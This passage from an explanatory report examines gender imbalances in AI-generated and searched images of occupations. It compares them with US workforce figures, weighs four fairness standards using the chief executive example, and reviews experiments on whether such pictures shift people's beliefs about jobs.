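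Hirota and colleagues think no benchmark can remove all such features, and recommend publishing each bias score with a measure of how much it changes under these alterations. Researchers can likewise report how much the gap between images and workforce data changes with the choice of workforce category. Gupta and Brown found 8 to 20% women in pictures of cleaners, at least 26 points below their combined workforce figure of 46%. Compared with janitors alone, about 29% of whom are women in their figures, the shortfall is at least 9 points. Changing the category reduces the gap by about 17 points, but the pictures underrepresent women in both comparisons.

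### Why agreement doesn't rule out a stereotype

A model can match the workforce data because two errors cancel. Women are 87.3% of registered nurses, or odds of about 6.9 to 1. If a stereotype doubles those odds and a male default halves them, the model still shows 87.3% women. Checking one occupation would reveal neither error, but a line fitted to many occupations would at least reveal the male default.

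Accurate knowledge can also lead to biased conclusions about individuals. Gygax and colleagues discuss a well-known riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who sees his injured son cries out, "that is my son!" Many people can't solve it because it doesn't occur to them that the surgeon is the boy's mother. They may know roughly how many surgeons are women and still treat "most surgeons are men" as "this surgeon is a man". A VLM that always gives the more likely gender makes the same mistake.

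A correct percentage can also accompany an unfounded belief about ability. Gygax and colleagues describe a study in which adolescents said who would succeed in 15 occupations. Their answers followed the gender balance that people perceive in those jobs, as though the majority gender were better at them. Measuring the percentage of women a model associates with each job can't detect this kind of belief.

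Stereotypes can also influence the workforce itself. Gygax and colleagues give the example of mathematics, where a common belief that women are worse at the subject may discourage girls from mathematical careers and also lead people to picture mathematicians as men. The workforce figure and the mental picture then agree because the same prejudice shaped both.

### What evidence would support each explanation

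The explanations predict different results, so a researcher who finds a gap can test them against each other.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Training data | The model's percentages match those in training pictures with comparable captions, job by job, and retraining on rebalanced pictures moves them |
| People's beliefs | Where human ratings and workforce shares disagree, the model follows the ratings |
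| General male default | The fitted line lies below 50% for balanced jobs, and men also dominate when the prompt names no job |
| Measurement artefact | The gap shrinks or reverses with another BLS row, another wording, reversed answer options or altered backgrounds |
| Stereotype about a particular job | The job stays far from the fitted line with new pictures and prompts, in the direction that human ratings predict |

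More than one explanation can apply to the same gap. For the faceless hairdressers, the evidence so far favors a male default, plus something that makes the models associate hairdressers with men even more strongly than they do workers in other mostly female jobs.

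## Whether a model should match the workforce

Researchers can measure the gap between a model and the workforce, but they cannot determine by measurement whether developers should close it. Calling the gap a "bias" often obscures this distinction because it assumes that the workforce share is the right target.

Hall and colleagues point out that a gender-neutral image search has no correct ranking. One of their scores compares the results with a "desired" share, which the researcher has to supply. If 30 of the first 100 results for "chief executive" show women, that is 3 percentage points below women's share of the workforce in that occupation and 20 below an even split.

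### Four standards for one job

Women were 33.0% of the 1.8 million US chief executives in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Household Data Annual Averages*. The table shows how four possible standards apply to that job.

| Standard | Image generator | Image search | Description of one photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the workforce | Women in about 33 of 100 pictures | Women in about 33 of the first 100 results | Sets no target, since one person can't be 33% female |
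| Show equal numbers | Women in about 50 of 100 pictures | Women in about 50 of the first 100 results | Sets no target, for the same reason |
| Treat men and women alike | The same office, clothes and pose for "a male chief executive" and "a female chief executive" | A ranking that ignores gender | The same job title for a man and a woman in the same scene |
| Decline to guess | Ask the user, or hide the person's gender | Ask the user, or offer a filter | "The person" or "they" |

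The choice of standard also affects which model looks best. In Contreras's comparison, Nova Canvas came closest to equal numbers of women and men, and Imagen 4 Fast came closest to the workforce's degree of gender imbalance.

### Matching the workforce

The argument for matching is accuracy. Someone who sees 33 women in 100 pictures of chief executives learns correctly that men hold about two-thirds of these jobs in the United States. Kay and colleagues used this standard for Google's image search in 2015. Many current generators show a smaller share of women than the workforce has, so matching would also put more women in their pictures.

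The main objection to matching the workforce is that its gender shares partly reflect past exclusion. If employers kept women out of top jobs for decades, a generator that copies the resulting shares will keep showing that imbalance to people who are choosing careers now. Each share also applies to only one country and one year, so a generator that matched the 28% in Pew's 2018 comparison would now be 5 points too low.

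The right target is sometimes unclear. Gupta and Brown matched "scientist" to a broad group that is 48% women, but they note that women are about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists. If a generator draws physicists when asked for "a scientist", either 20% or 48% could be the right target.

Even if an image generator matches the workforce exactly, few users will see the accurate mix. If it offers four pictures at a time and draws each one independently, 20% of the people who ask for a chief executive will see four men (0.67⁴ = 0.20). For firefighters, 5.1% of whom are women, the figure is 81%.

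### Showing equal numbers

Someone who asks for "a chief executive" usually wants an example rather than a statistic, and a woman is as good an example as a man. If a model shows equal numbers of men and women, its developers also don't have to choose which BLS occupational category, country and year to match. A more ambitious argument for balance is that girls who see only men in a job may rule it out. That argument depends on how much pictures influence viewers.

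An even split between men and women has the drawback of misrepresenting the current workforce. It overstates women's share of chief executives by 17 percentage points and shows women as firefighters at nearly ten times their actual share. Viewers might conclude that the barriers to women in these jobs have gone. In jobs that women mostly do, an even split understates their share. Women make up 87% of nurses in the workforce but would make up 50% of nurses in the images.

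### Treating a man and a woman alike

Xiao and colleagues base their test on individual fairness, the principle that similar individuals should get equal treatment. Group fairness instead compares results between whole groups. Xiao and colleagues measure individual fairness by comparing either a model's probabilities or only its final answers.

A model can pass a test that compares its answers for men and women but fail one that compares its probabilities. Suppose it has to choose between "chief executive" and "executive secretary", a pair on which Xiao and colleagues found especially severe bias. If it gives "chief executive" a probability of 0.8 for a man at a desk and 0.6 for a woman at the same desk (the numbers are invented), it answers "chief executive" both times despite the 20-point difference.

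This standard protects the person in the photograph and doesn't require workforce figures, because a woman who runs a company is a chief executive whether women hold 33% of such jobs or 3%.

However, the standard of equal treatment doesn't determine what to draw for "a chief executive", because the prompt describes no particular person. It applies only once the user specifies a gender. The generators that Chakraborty and colleagues tested would fail it, since they tended to show men working and women posing.

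In image search, equal treatment reproduces any gender imbalance in the available photographs. If 250 of 1,000 suitable photographs show women and the ranking ignores gender, about 25 of the first 100 results will show women. Hall and colleagues gave their models equal numbers of men and women to rank, so equal treatment and equal numbers had the same target in their test, but the targets will usually differ on the open web.

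### Declining to guess

A system that describes one photograph can leave gender out by writing "a chief executive at a desk". This avoids calling a woman "he", an error that Hall and colleagues say weakens the representation of women in jobs such as medicine and can also harm LGBTQ people. They also warn that a model needs to recognize gender to do well on their test, and that automatic gender recognition can threaten the dignity and safety of transgender and nonbinary people.

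A model that declines to state a person's gender leaves out information that some users want. A blind person sorting family photographs may need to know whether a picture shows an aunt or an uncle. Neutral wording also has to be consistent. If a model writes "he" for men and "the person" for women, its descriptions will still mention mostly men.

An image generator can't avoid choosing a gender so easily, because it has to draw someone. It can ask the user to choose, which is slow, or show the person from behind. But hiding the face may leave other gender cues, such as the pink scrubs that strengthened the female signal in Marin-Llobet and colleagues' pictures of nurses.

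### Why a percentage doesn't justify a guess about one person

Concluding that a particular chief executive is a man because most chief executives are men is the same mistake as in the surgeon riddle. The table shows what happens if a system has to label the gender of 100 chief executives, 33 of them women, based only on their job.

| Rule | Women called men | Men called women | Total errors | Share labeled women |
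|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "man" | 33 | 0 | 33 | 0% |
| Answer "woman" at random 33% of the time | 22 | 22 | 44 | 33% |
| Answer "woman" at random half the time | 16.5 | 33.5 | 50 | 50% |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Always guessing the majority makes the fewest errors of the three guessing rules, but across the whole occupation it would mislabel about 595,000 women and no men. The second rule reproduces the workforce share exactly but is wrong more often. A model can therefore move closer to the workforce share while mislabeling more individuals, or the reverse.

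A system could combine the workforce share with what the photograph shows. In an occupation where 33 percent of workers are women, Bayes' rule implies that the system would make the fewest errors by answering "woman" only when the person's appearance favors that answer by more than 67 to 33, or about 2 to 1. For firefighters, the evidence would have to favor "woman" by almost 19 to 1, so the system would still answer "man" if a firefighter's appearance favored "woman" by 10 to 1. This rule keeps total errors low by requiring stronger evidence to answer "woman" in jobs where few women work.

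The calculation also assumes that the photograph shows a randomly chosen US chief executive, which isn't true of a picture taken in another country or at a conference for women in business. When a model describes a single photograph, equal treatment is a better guide than either percentage, and declining to state a gender is better when gender is neither visible nor relevant.

### Whether pictures change beliefs about jobs

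The argument about discouragement needs evidence that pictures affect what people believe. The best-known experiment is by Guilbeault and colleagues, who recruited a nationally representative US sample in March 2022 and randomly assigned participants to three groups. One searched Google Images for pictures of occupations, one searched Google News for written descriptions of occupations, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. In total, 423 people finished.

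Each person searched for 22 occupations from a set of 54. After each search, they uploaded what they found and rated the gender they associated with the occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The researchers measured how far the ratings were from zero in either direction.

The image group's ratings were 0.06 further from zero than those of either other group (P < 0.001), while the text and control groups hardly differed. Converted to a percentage of women, 0.06 is about 3 points. The difference was much larger for some occupations. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

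The effect seems real but small, and it may not last, since people gave each rating just after handling a picture. A test of automatic associations between men and science gave weaker results. The image group scored higher than the control group, and still did three days later, but its lead over the text group could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive. They describe the experiment as a successful replication of their earlier one, which had no control group.

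The experiment shows that pictures can shift beliefs about occupations, but not that they made those beliefs less accurate. Gygax and colleagues found that people underestimate how uneven the gender split in occupations is, so stronger associations may have brought some of the ratings closer to the actual split in the workforce.

Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, ran the closest follow-up with AI-generated pictures. In three studies with 1,881 people in total, most participants saw Stable Diffusion XL pictures, four for each of 12 occupations. The researchers controlled how many of the pictures showed women. They then used response speed to score how strongly people linked brilliance with men rather than women, with higher scores meaning a stronger link to men.

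| Pictures shown | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All of the stereotypical gender | 0.18 | – | – |
| Equal numbers | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All of the other gender | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotypical pictures didn't strengthen the link, and equal numbers didn't weaken it. Reversing the stereotype clearly weakened it in Study 1. In Study 2, the reduction was significant only compared with people who saw no pictures (p = .049), and in Study 3 it disappeared. Averaged over the three studies, the reduction compared with the objects-only group is about 0.04 (standard error 0.02), so it could be due to chance. Sim and colleagues suggest that heavy political news in early 2025 may have weakened the effect in Study 3, but they didn't test this.

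These results don't contradict the Google experiment, because associating men with brilliance is different from a belief about who does a job. But they make it seem less likely that briefly seeing balanced pictures will change deeper attitudes. Years of exposure might change them, but an experiment this short can't test that.

Pictures may influence people more when they know little about a job. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022) showed people pictures of workers in unfamiliar professions, with either nine men for every woman or equal numbers of each. According to Sim and colleagues' summary, people who saw the more stereotypical pictures favored men more in hiring decisions.

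AI pictures can also shift judgments about a familiar job. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested this with 100 people, using Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men. Participants repeatedly chose the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces. They picked the White man about 32% of the time before seeing the AI pictures and significantly more often afterward. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns didn't change. The pictures varied in both race and gender, so the result can't be attributed to gender alone.

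Pictures of workers can mislead people about age even when the percentage of women is right. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, asked 459 people to estimate the average age of workers in various occupations. Those who had just uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who had uploaded a picture of a man.

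That figure probably overstates the influence of the pictures. Compared with the control group, age estimates were 1.75 years lower after a picture of a woman and 0.64 years higher after one of a man, a gap of only 2.4 years. People also chose their own pictures, and even in the control group, those who thought of a job as mostly female guessed a lower age. Once this is accounted for, the pictures widened the gap by 0.84 years. US census data show no clear age difference between working men and women, so a generator could match the 33.0% figure and still mislead by making its female chief executives younger than its male ones.

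### What people say they want

In their third study, Sim and colleagues asked 525 people to choose a policy for image generators. Of these, 44% chose accurate proportions, 32.4% chose equal numbers, and 18.3% said it doesn't matter. Another 4% wanted pictures that counter the stereotype, and 1.3% wanted exaggerated differences. Most women who had seen only objects preferred accuracy, but women who had seen equal or reversed pictures leaned toward equal numbers. Men mostly preferred accuracy whatever they had seen.

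The survey shows little support for exaggerating gender imbalances, though it can't settle which standard is right. For chief executives, the two most popular standards, accuracy and equality, conflict only when a generator shows between 33 and 50% women. A generator that shows 10% fails both, as does the version of Stable Diffusion that drew social workers as mostly men. Developers can correct these errors without deciding which standard should take priority.
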